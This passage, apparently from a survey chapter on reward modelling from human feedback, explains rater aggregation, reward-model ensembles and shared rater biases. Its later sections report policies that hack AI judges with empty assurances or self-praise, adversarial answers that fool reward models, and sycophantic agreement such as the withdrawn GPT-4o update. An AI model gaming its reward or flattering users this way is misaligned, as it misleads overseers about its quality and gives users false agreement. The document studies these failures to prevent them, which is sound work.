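The majority vote is right on all the ordinary pairs and wrong on all the others. Ann's choices match it on 72 ordinary pairs and 20 confident-answer pairs, so her estimated accuracy is 92%, the same as Ben's. Cara's choices match it on 72 ordinary pairs and no others, so the first estimate of her accuracy is 72%.

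| Rater | True accuracy | First estimate | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 72% | 92% | 91% |
| Ben | 72% | 92% | 91% |
| Cara | 92% | 72% | 67% |

The method ends up assigning a 98% probability to the wrong answer on each of the 20 confident-answer pairs. It makes 20 errors, while following Cara alone would result in eight. A developer who used these scores to decide which raters to keep would dismiss the best one.

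The mistake comes from treating agreement as evidence of accuracy. If two raters err independently and have accuracies a and b, then

2 × (share of pairs on which they agree) − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1).

Ann and Ben agree on 84 pairs, and each agrees with Cara on 64. The final estimates satisfy all three equations and reproduce every pattern of votes, so a test of the model's fit could not reveal the problem. Passonneau and Carpenter point out that agreement overstates accuracy when raters are biased in the same direction. In the extreme case, two raters who always pick the wrong one of two options agree every time.

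A second solution, which reverses every answer, fits equally well. It gives Ann and Ben accuracies of 9% and Cara 33%. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest excluding it by assuming that raters are mostly right, as most corrected losses also do. Here that assumption leaves the first solution, which is wrong on all 20 confident-answer pairs.

Expert answers can help, depending on how the developer uses them. The *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) started Dawid-Skene from 400 human-labelled items to combine the labels of two AI classifiers. In the example with Ann, Ben and Cara, starting from the raters' true accuracies would not be enough. The method would at first give the right answer a probability of 63% on the confident-answer pairs, but this would fall to 48% after one update, and further updates would lead back to the estimates in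 the table. Fixing the accuracies at their true values would prevent this and leave eight errors instead of 20.

Ibrahim and colleagues describe methods that allow for dependence between raters by grouping those whose answers are strongly correlated and estimating one shared opinion for each group. In a simulation with 80 raters in four groups, these methods were more accurate than methods that did not account for the groups. Grouping Ann and Ben would stop them from outvoting Cara two to one, but there would be no way to tell from the labels whether their shared opinion or Cara's is right.

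Allowing for difficult questions is less useful here. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes a model called GLAD, in which the probability of a correct label is

1 / (1 + e^(−αβ)),

where α is the rater's ability and β is how easy the item is. As β falls to zero, even a very able rater is reduced to guessing. The confident-answer pairs are misleading, which is different from being hard in this sense. A negative β could represent a misleading item, but then the ablest raters would be the most likely to get it wrong, which is the opposite of what happened with Cara.

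### How many independent raters a group is worth

When raters give scores, a formula shows how quickly shared errors limit the benefit of hiring more of them. Suppose that each of J raters makes errors with variance σ², and that the errors of any two raters have a correlation of ρ. The average of their scores then has an error variance of

σ² × [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J].

The first term comes from each rater's own variance and shrinks as J grows. The second comes from the covariance between raters and approaches ρ. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use the formula for AI judges, but the algebra is the same for people. Dividing σ² by this variance gives the number of independent raters who would do equally well:

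effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

With an illustrative correlation of 0.3, ten raters count as 2.7 independent raters and a hundred count as 3.3. Adding more raters can never raise this number above 1/ρ, which is also about 3.3. Lowering the correlation helps far more than adding raters. Ten raters with a correlation of 0.1 count as 5.3 independent raters, more than a hundred with a correlation of 0.3.

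Raters' errors can be this correlated even if the raters never communicate. In the 10,000 comparisons, two raters' errors have a correlation of 0.34, solely because only some pairs mislead people. Ten raters would therefore count as about 2.5 independent ones.

Disagreement between raters does not measure the error they share. Afrin and Shihab divide each judge's error into a part c that all judges share and a part u that belongs to that judge alone. If these parts are independent, the average of J judges has error variance Var(c) + Var(u)/J, while the expected disagreement is Var(u) × (J − 1)/J. The expected disagreement does not depend on c, so judges can agree closely even when their shared error is large.

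They also prove that scores alone cannot identify the shared part of the raters' error. Suppose the raters give two answers average scores of 8 and 6. The answers may deserve those scores, or they may deserve 5 and 6, with every rater overrating the first by 3. The recorded scores would be the same in both cases, but the better answer would be different. The developer needs outside evidence, such as an expert audit, to tell the cases apart.

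If the developer measures each rater's error as the difference from one expert's score, the expert's own mistakes appear in every rater's measured error and look like a shared bias. Suppose raters have an error variance of 1 and a true correlation of 0.3, and the expert has an independent error variance of 0.5. The measured correlation is then (0.3 + 0.5) / (1 + 0.5), or 0.53, and ten raters seem to be worth only 1.7 independent ones. Afrin and Shihab correct for this with two outside references whose errors are independent. They measure the raters' errors against each reference and calculate the covariance between the two sets of measurements, which removes the references' own noise on average. This correction does not work if the two references share a mistake.

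### When raters want different things

All of these methods assume that one answer is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a condition of every jury theorem. When raters disagree because they want different things, Dawid-Skene treats the disagreement as error and estimates low accuracy for people with unusual tastes.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. This includes who the rater is, what they were instructed to look for, and passing influences on their judgement. In the paper's example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Low-income students need to hear about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme, but most users who give feedback have high incomes and prefer other content, so the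 chatbot learns to mention the grant less often.

Suppose that 80% of users have high incomes and find the information a small nuisance, with a value of −1, while it is worth 10 to the other 20%. Its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so including it does more good than harm. But a comparison records only which answer someone prefers, not how much it matters to them. If everyone chooses according to their own interest, 80% of the comparisons go against including the information, and the reward model scores the answer that includes it 1.4 lower.

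Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with more than two possible answers, the reward model ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give any score to any answer. Suppose 60% of raters rank a detailed answer first, a medium one second and a short one last, and the other 40% rank them medium, short, detailed. Under these assumptions, the reward model scores the medium answer highest, even though most raters prefer the detailed one.

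| Answer | Preferred to detailed | Preferred to medium | Preferred to short | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Medium | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Short | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The medium answer gets the highest reward, although most raters prefer the detailed one. If the developer had left out the short answer, which nobody ranks first, the detailed answer would have got the highest reward. The ranking therefore depends partly on which answers the developer chooses to compare.

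Borda counts also give raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who like detail claim to prefer the short answer to the medium one, the medium answer's average falls to 40%, the short one's rises to 50%, and the detailed answer wins with 60%. These raters are misreporting to get the answer they prefer, not to damage the model, which makes them harder to distinguish from people who really do like short answers second best.

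Better training on the same comparisons cannot solve the Pell Grant problem in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Numerical ratings of how much each answer is worth would make it possible in principle to recover that ranking, provided that a rating of 7 means the same for everyone. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that a small group with extreme preferences could dominate such an average.

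### Distributions, juries and separate models

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. In one version, the reward model gives answer A a mean score μ(A) and a standard deviation s(A). The probability that a rater prefers A to B is then

Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training chooses the means and spreads that make the recorded choices most probable. A second version predicts probabilities for a fixed set of possible scores. A wide spread suggests that something missing from the reward model's input affects how people judge the answer.

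They tested this on HH-RLHF, where raters judged some comparisons for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The combined dataset has no label to show the reward model which standard applied. They then counted how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. They also measured how often each model's scores matched raters' judgements of helpfulness.

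| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, combined data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, average score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed set of scores, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed set of scores, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

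Predicting a distribution did not help by itself. The harmful answer won more often than with the ordinary combined model until the researchers switched to a cautious score, the 1st percentile of each answer's predicted scores. This almost halved the rate, from 25.1% to 13.4%, but lowered agreement about helpfulness by two percentage points. The test compared scores for existing answers and did not train a policy. It also concerned two sets of instructions, so it is only indirect evidence about groups of people with different values.

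For such groups, a cautious score can favour either side depending on where the scale starts. In the Pell Grant example, suppose leaving the information out has a value of 0 for everyone. Including it then has a worst case of −1, so a cautious system leaves it out. Now suppose instead that, for low-income students, leaving it out has a value of −10 and including it has a value of 0. The worst case is then −10 without the information and −1 with it, so the system includes it, even though both scales produce the same comparisons.

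*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead trains several reward functions so that, for any two answers, the share of functions that prefer one matches the share of raters who do. If 80% of raters prefer the answer that leaves out the Pell Grant information, about 80% of the functions should too. This preserves the disagreement without requiring the developer to define groups in advance. In the paper's experiments, the two shares matched more closely, which shows that the functions represent the disagreement better, but not that users receive better answers.

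Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, predicts how each individual rater would judge an item. The developer chooses the make-up of a jury, for example six low-income and six high-income students, and the system combines the predicted judgements of people who fit that description. This requires information about the raters' backgrounds and enough labels from each group to predict its members' judgements.

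A developer with the same information can also train a separate reward model for each group. This keeps the groups' preferences apart, but the scores still do not measure how much the choice matters to each group. If low-income students choose the Pell Grant information 95% of the time and high-income students reject it 95% of the time, one model scores it 2.9 above the alternative and the other scores it 2.9 below, even though it is a benefit of 10 to the first group and a nuisance of only 1 to the second.

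### Who chooses the weights

To combine these two models into one reward, the developer has to decide how much weight to give each group. If the groups are weighted by their share of users, including the Pell Grant information scores 1.8 lower than leaving it out. Equal weights produce a tie, and including it scores higher only if low-income students get more than half the weight. A jury has the same problem, because its make-up determines the result. If twelve predicted jurors vote by income group, the information is included when seven of them are low-income students but not when only five are.

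A developer who recruits more varied raters must still decide how to combine their judgements. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that people with different social positions can expose each other's blind spots, and that a balanced model can emerge from raters who each hold a clear viewpoint. This is a good reason to recruit widely when a question has a right answer, since people with different backgrounds may make less correlated errors. When raters differ in their values, the effect of recruiting widely depends on how the developer combines the feedback. For example, if the share of low-income raters rises from 20% to 40%, an ordinary reward model still scores the Pell Grant information 0.4 lower.

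Sometimes the developer can avoid combining the groups' judgements. A chatbot that knows a student's family income can mention the grant to those who qualify and leave it out for others, provided that students will share the information and the recorded differences reflect settled preferences rather than unstable opinions. For rules that must be the same for everyone, such as which requests the chatbot should refuse, the developer still has to choose how much weight each group gets, and the comparisons cannot show which choice is fair.

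## Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble of reward models combines the scores of several models trained on the same labels. Unlike voting among raters, it does not change the labels before training. Its main purpose is to prevent reward hacking, on the theory that if one model scores a bad answer too highly, the others will not.

### How a policy finds a reward model's errors

A reward model can be right on average and still mislead a policy, because training favours high scores and some high scores are mistakes. Best-of-n sampling is the simplest example. The policy generates n answers to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. A randomly chosen answer has an average error of zero, but the highest-scoring of 32 answers has an average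 score of 2.9, and half of that, about 1.5, is error.

Reinforcement learning changes which answers the policy writes, and can push them far from anything in the comparisons the reward model was trained on, so the reward model has to extrapolate. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual result, over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality rises for a time and then often falls.

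Reward errors are most dangerous when a policy can exploit the same one on many prompts. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) trained policies with an automatic checker that accepted some wrong responses, and varied how many prompts shared the same accepted wrong response while keeping the overall rate of false acceptance fixed. The starting policy exploited the checker in 12.8% of cases. After training, the rate was 2.5% when each wrong response worked on one prompt in 64, and 16.0% when the same wrong response worked on every prompt. The increase from 12.8% to 16.0% is within the margin of error, but the difference between 2.5% and 16.0% is not. Policies with separate parameters for each prompt showed almost no such difference, so the likely cause is that a trick learned on one prompt carries over to others.

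### Ways of combining the scores

The rules for combining scores differ in which mistakes they tolerate:

- The mean assumes that the members' errors mostly cancel. It gives every member equal influence, so one very large error can still raise the result.
- The median assumes that fewer than half of the members overrate a bad answer.
- The minimum needs only one member that does not overrate it. In return, one member that underrates a good answer can sink it.
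- The mean minus the standard deviation assumes that disagreement is a sign of error. Coste and colleagues use a similar rule, which subtracts the variance multiplied by a constant λ.
- Weight averaging combines the models' parameters into one model instead of combining their scores. It assumes that the parameters correspond, which is reasonable when all the models start from the same pretrained network.

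The table applies the first four rules to invented scores from five reward models. The fair answer should score 1, the good one 2 and the bad ones 0.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair, scored about right by all | 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Good, underrated by one | 2, 2, 2, 2, −3 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 |
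| Bad, overrated by one | 6, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −1.2 |
| Bad, overrated by all | 2.2, 2.1, 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

Every rule except the mean ranks the answer that one model overrated below the fair answer. The answer that all five models overrated ranks first under every rule, though it ties with the good answer under the median.

The scores also need a common zero point. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference in score between answers to the same prompt, so one model might score two answers 1 and 0 while another scores them 10 and 11. The minimum would then always come from the first model, and the second model's preference would be ignored. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) solves this by adding a small penalty on the square of the two scores' sum, which pulls the average of each pair towards zero.

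Running five large reward models takes about five times as much compute as running one. Weight averaging, which Ramé and colleagues introduced for reward models in 2024, avoids the extra compute by merging the models into one, but the merged model gives only one score, so there is no measure of disagreement. Giving one shared network several output heads also saves compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that three heads reduced over-optimisation compared with a single reward model. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which separate LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added parameters, resisted reward hacking better than separate heads. This may be because members that share fewer parameters also share fewer errors.

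### Early results on synthetic and human data

Coste and colleagues ran the first systematic test, using a method from Gao and colleagues in which a large reward model stands in for people. This "gold" model, with 7 billion parameters, labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts and later judged the finished policies. The researchers trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models on these labels, and in one version they first reversed 25% of the labels at random. The models in each ensemble were trained on the same data and differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting values of the output layer and the order of the training examples.

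With best-of-n sampling, the ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% on clean labels and 75% on noisy ones, compared with the average single model. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no over-optimisation even when the system chose from 12,500 answers, but the mean over-optimised on noisy labels. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation, but eliminated it only after the researchers added a small penalty, with a weight of 0.01, for moving away from the starting policy. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

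These tests favored ensembles in one respect, because the same gold model supplied the labels and the final scores. The labels therefore contained random errors but no bias relative to those scores. Human raters do have biases, and Eisenstein and colleagues got less encouraging results with human data.

They pretrained a T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, with different random seeds, and fine-tuned each copy five times for each task. This gave 25 reward models per task and size. The models in each set of 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models were right about 71% of the time, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point.

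Using the reward models to select summaries exposed differences that this test had missed. When two of the largest models each picked the best of 64 summaries, they chose the same one 43% of the time if they came from the same pretraining run and 26% of the time if they came from different runs. On average, a model gave its own choice a score of 2.88, while other models from the same run gave it 2.63 and models from different runs gave it 2.35. Comparing scores within a run therefore revealed less than half as much inflation as comparing them across runs.

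The next table shows how often the chosen answer beat one from the starting policy. Each ensemble averages the scores of five reward models. The system chose from 64 summaries or 32 dialogue answers.

| Task and size of each reward model | Single model | Ensemble from one pretraining run | Ensemble from different runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million parameters | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
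| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Diversity in pretraining helped in every row, but larger models also did better. On summaries, five 770-million-parameter models from different pretraining runs, 3.9 billion parameters in total, did about as well as a single model with 3 billion. The combining rule mattered little. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and the cautious rules did slightly better only for the smallest models on summaries.

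The win rates come from a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, so its errors may match those of the models it was judging. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore checked the largest models' results with PaLM 2, a general language model that was not trained on the comparisons. It also rated ensembles above single models, but it found more cases in which reinforcement learning had made the answers worse.

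Reinforcement learning moved the policies much further from their starting point than best-of-n sampling did. When the penalty for this movement was weakened from 0.1 to 0.01 in the summary task, the evaluator's average score fell from −0.40 to −1.78 with the smallest single reward models. With an ensemble of models of that size from different runs, it fell from −0.37 to −0.82, a drop about a third as large.

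Some changes in the policies' behaviour were almost the same with or without an ensemble. In dialogue, lists made up about 8% of both the chosen and the rejected answers in the human comparisons. After training against the ensemble, about 50% of the policy's answers were lists, and training against three of its five members individually had the same effect. Summaries doubled in length, as did the passages they copied from the original post. On a third task, where the reward measured factual consistency, the policy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, since fewer claims leave less room for error.

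The lists are surprising because the raters had shown no clear preference for them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for answers close to the boundary between good and bad, but underestimate it for answers far from the training data, where several models can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The 50% figure shows a large shift that the data did not justify, but it is only indirect evidence of a loss of quality, because nobody measured whether people disliked the lists.

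### What search does to a shared error

Averaging reward models changes which errors a policy gains most from exploiting. If one of five models overrates an answer by 5, the mean rises by 1, but if all five overrate it by 2, the mean rises by 2. A policy trained to maximize the mean therefore gains more from the smaller, shared error.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging reward models from different training runs reduces reward hacking, and derives how quickly. But adding runs only brings the average closer to the training procedure's expected result. In the example of 10,000 comparisons, every reward model trained on enough data scores the confident wrong answer about 0.85 higher than the hesitant right one. Averaging a hundred such models leaves the same gap, and because the models hardly disagree, penalizing disagreement barely changes it.

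Afrin and Shihab, in their preprint of August 2026, calculate how much harm the remaining error can do when a system picks the best of K answers by their average score. Let z be the error in an answer's average score, leaving aside any error that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Their main assumption is that large values of z are no more likely than under a normal distribution with variance v, in the precise sense that the average of e^(λz) is at most e^(λ²v/2) for every λ. The bound then takes three steps:

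1. For any positive λ, the average of the largest error among the K answers is at most (1/λ) × ln(average of e^(λ × largest error)).
2. The exponential of the largest error is one of K such exponentials, so it cannot exceed their sum. The average of the largest error is therefore at most (ln K)/λ + λv/2.
3. This expression is smallest when λ = √(2 ln K / v), which gives √(2v ln K).

The selected answer's average score exceeds its true quality by no more than this amount, apart from any error common to all the answers. For the loss of quality, compare the selected answer with the best one available. The selected answer scored at least as high, so it can be worse only by as much as its error exceeds the other's. The gap between two errors is at most the largest minus the smallest, and hence

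average loss of quality ≤ 2√(2v ln K).

The bound grows slowly with the number of answers, K, because it scales with the square root of ln K. Squaring K, for example from 32 to 1,024, raises the bound by 41%. But the bound keeps growing as K increases, and extra reward models can offset this only by reducing v, which has a floor when errors are correlated. The table shows the bound on the overstated score if each model's error has a variance of 1 and any two models' errors have a correlation of 0.3.

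| Reward models | v | Best of 32 answers | Best of 1,024 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.63 | 3.72 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 1.60 | 2.26 |
| Unlimited | 0.30 | 1.44 | 2.04 |

If a developer with ten reward models increases the search from 32 answers to 1,024, adding more models of the same kind cannot restore the old bound.

These are upper limits, and the real harm can be much smaller. If quality and error are both normal, with variances of 1 and 0.37, choosing the best of 32 answers loses about 0.3 in quality on average, while the bound allows 3.2. Afrin and Shihab claim that the rate of growth is exact for the largest error when errors are independent and normal, but not for the loss of quality.

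In a simulation with normal errors, they tried 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and number of answers. None exceeded the bounds, and the loss of quality never rose above 12% of its limit. The simulation checks the calculation but doesn't test whether real reward models have normal errors.

The main test on real models used five small reward models from three families and school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. A weak language model wrote 32 answers to each problem. At least one answer was correct for about 37% of the 120 test problems, but the answer with the highest mean score across the ensemble was correct for only 10%. The full ensemble picked correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did on average, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. No other way of combining the scores did detectably better than the mean. Afrin and Shihab also tried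 to certify a limit on the harm for this task, but their 80 pairs of answers gave only a trivial limit, and they estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs.

The theory does not cover most policy training either. It allows each new answer to depend on earlier scores only if the errors stay as well behaved as before. A policy that learns where the ensemble is wrong breaks that condition, because training then steers it toward answers with larger errors.

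### Larger models also make the same mistakes

The reward models in these tests were small, and developers now often use large language models as judges. These judges can make correlated errors even when they come from different companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine large models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged how one sentence relates to another on 1,000 items, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as only 2.2 independent judges.

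All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items and the best single model on 71.8%, and on two similar datasets the best single model did better than the vote. People also disagree on some of the items, but Kohli found that differences in item difficulty explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel and nine independent voters with the same error patterns.

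Other studies also find that judges' errors are correlated, but the effect on accuracy varies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten open models were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges, and that shared errors remained across different model families, prompt styles and training seeds. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses AI judges to check product data for online shops, 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so a new family added more than a new prompt. The SynthAVE panel was more accurate than any of its members, unlike Kohli's. Whether voting helps therefore depends on the members' relative accuracy as well as their correlation, since weaker judges with similar errors can outvote a strong one.

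These studies measured errors on fixed items that no policy had tried to exploit. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a policy using AI judges' evaluations as the reward. Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, solved GSM8K problems, and a judge read each solution and answered "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability the judge gave to "Yes". When the policy acted as its own judge, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to the result of training with the true answers.

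When the researchers then kept training, the reward continued to rise but accuracy collapsed. The solutions filled up with empty assurances that the answer was the only logical conclusion, or repeated the final answer many times. The researchers replaced the single judge with the average of four, adding models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. This made the reward curve smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because the policy had found phrases that most of the judges scored highly.

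This is stronger evidence against relying on an ensemble than the list-formatted answers, because GSM8K has known answers, so the fall in accuracy doesn't depend on taste. However, the judges were small models that answered a question and had not been trained on human comparisons. Rentschler and Roberts also tested only the average of the judges' log-probabilities, and using the minimum might have worked for longer.

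Giving the judge outside information worked better than adding more judges. When the researchers showed the judge the true answer on 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) takes a similar approach to training a model that predicts how software environments respond to an agent's actions. After a policy learned to raise an AI judge's score by praising itself, a rule-based checker was added to supply part of the reward.

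### Using disagreement to find bad answers

The penalty for disagreement tries to steer the policy away from answers on which reward models differ. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, deliberately search for such answers and use them to repair the reward model. Their method, Adv-RM, works in rounds:

1. Take the reward model to be repaired and a second one for comparison.
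2. Train an adversarial policy by reinforcement learning to write answers that the first model scores above a normal answer to the same prompt, but the second scores very low.
3. Keep the answers on which the two models differ far more than they do on normal answers.
4. Pair each with a normal answer, label the normal one as better, and add about 1,000 such pairs to the human comparisons.
5. Train a new reward model from scratch on the enlarged dataset and repeat. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded.

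The new pairs need no human labels, so the method depends on large disagreements reliably indicating a bad answer. Bukharin and colleagues checked this with a gold reward model. Disagreement had almost no correlation with quality on answers from the normal policy (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 on the adversarial answers. Disagreement is therefore useful for detecting strange answers but not for judging ordinary ones, which is a reason to doubt rules that subtract it from every score.

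The attack worked on three leading reward models of the time. Four annotators judged a sample of the pairs in which the reward model had scored the adversarial answer higher. They found that answer worse than the alternative in 100% of cases for Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, 83% for Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter model and 79% for Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter model. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter model to text without punctuation. Attacks that worked on one model rarely worked on the others. But the method looks only for answers on which two models differ and would miss a weakness they share, so this result does not show that large reward models have different weaknesses.

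Policies trained with repaired reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with ordinary ones, and training was more stable than with the mean of an ensemble or a penalty for disagreement. The best policy was only slightly better, at least in the test with a gold model, so the main benefit was that developers had less need to stop training at the right moment. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, three times as many as ordinary training. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses bad answers that all the reward models score highly, so it could not be expected to remove the preference for lists or long summaries.

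Some alternatives need only one reward model. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, observed that scores are more reliable in some ranges than in others, and excluded answers with unreliable scores from policy training. Their results improved by 7.9% on the programming benchmark HumanEval but by only 0.7% on another, MBPP. They chose which scores to exclude by comparing rewards with actual performance, which is easy to measure for code and mathematics but much harder to measure for advice or essays.

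A developer can also spend the money on a better judge instead of more judges. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies showed severe reward hacking when trained against judges that did not reason before giving a verdict. When the judges did reason, a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, also gave the policies increasingly high scores during training. The scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, which suggests that the policies had discovered some effective strategy. They could have learned to give better answers or to exploit a weakness shared by the training judge and gpt-oss-120b, and only human evaluation or tasks with known answers could distinguish the two.

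## Biases that raters share

Cleaning, corrected losses, voting and ensembles mostly leave shared biases in place, and some of these methods strengthen them. The harm depends on how large these biases are among real raters. Researchers have measured several by comparing raters' choices with expert judgements, known answers or features of the text.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a user who is wrong. To find out whether preference data reward it, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 comparisons about helpfulness from HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. The researchers then fitted a regression that predicts the rater's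 choice:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

Each φ is +1, 0 or −1, depending on which answer has more of the feature, and each α is the weight raters seem to give that feature. The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer raters preferred, although truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points. Moving from 50% to 56% raises the reward by only 0.24, but a policy can gain that much by agreeing whenever a user states an opinion.

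In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and compared answers that convincingly agreed with each one to answers that corrected it. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that included an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. The 95% figure exaggerates the problem, because each agreeing answer was the best of 4,096 attempts according to a similar reward model, while the bare corrections were written by people.

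Crowdworkers usually preferred the explained correction too, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. Five people judged each pair without internet access, and they could not always tell a persuasive falsehood from the truth. Flattery is unlikely to explain their mistakes, because they were not the users who held the misconception.

However, agreement is often the right response, and preferring it is a bias only when the user is wrong. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore separated comparisons by whether the user's claim was valid. An AI grader scored how far each answer agreed with the user, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit support. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

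| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common outcome in all three datasets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the figures weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because raters generally like agreement. This conclusion is fair for HH-RLHF, where the preference for agreement mostly disappears when a moral claim is invalid, and for Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. But it does not fit Chatbot Arena, where the preference was larger for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones. The preference in Chatbot Arena also rose from 7.8 points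 when the stakes were low to 16.3 when they were high.

The difference may come from the raters' roles. Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, HH-RLHF crowdworkers pretended to be the user, and Community Alignment annotators may have judged answers with values in mind. But the datasets also contain different prompts and models, so the study cannot show which difference matters. Its margins are also raw counts, whereas the 2023 regression controlled for other features. The grader seems reasonably reliable, since it matched the majority of human labels on 92% of 299 examples.

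If most users' claims are valid, raters will mostly be right to prefer answers that agree with the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise the possibility that a reward model may then learn to reward agreement in general, even when the user is wrong.

### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI's account from May, attributes part of the change to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this reward and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also said that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

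The account gives no figures, and several changes happened at once, so it does not establish how much the ratings contributed. The problem was easy to miss because a small group of users who tried the new version before the launch seemed to like it. If users tend to approve of agreeable answers, a test that relies on their approval will favour those answers too.

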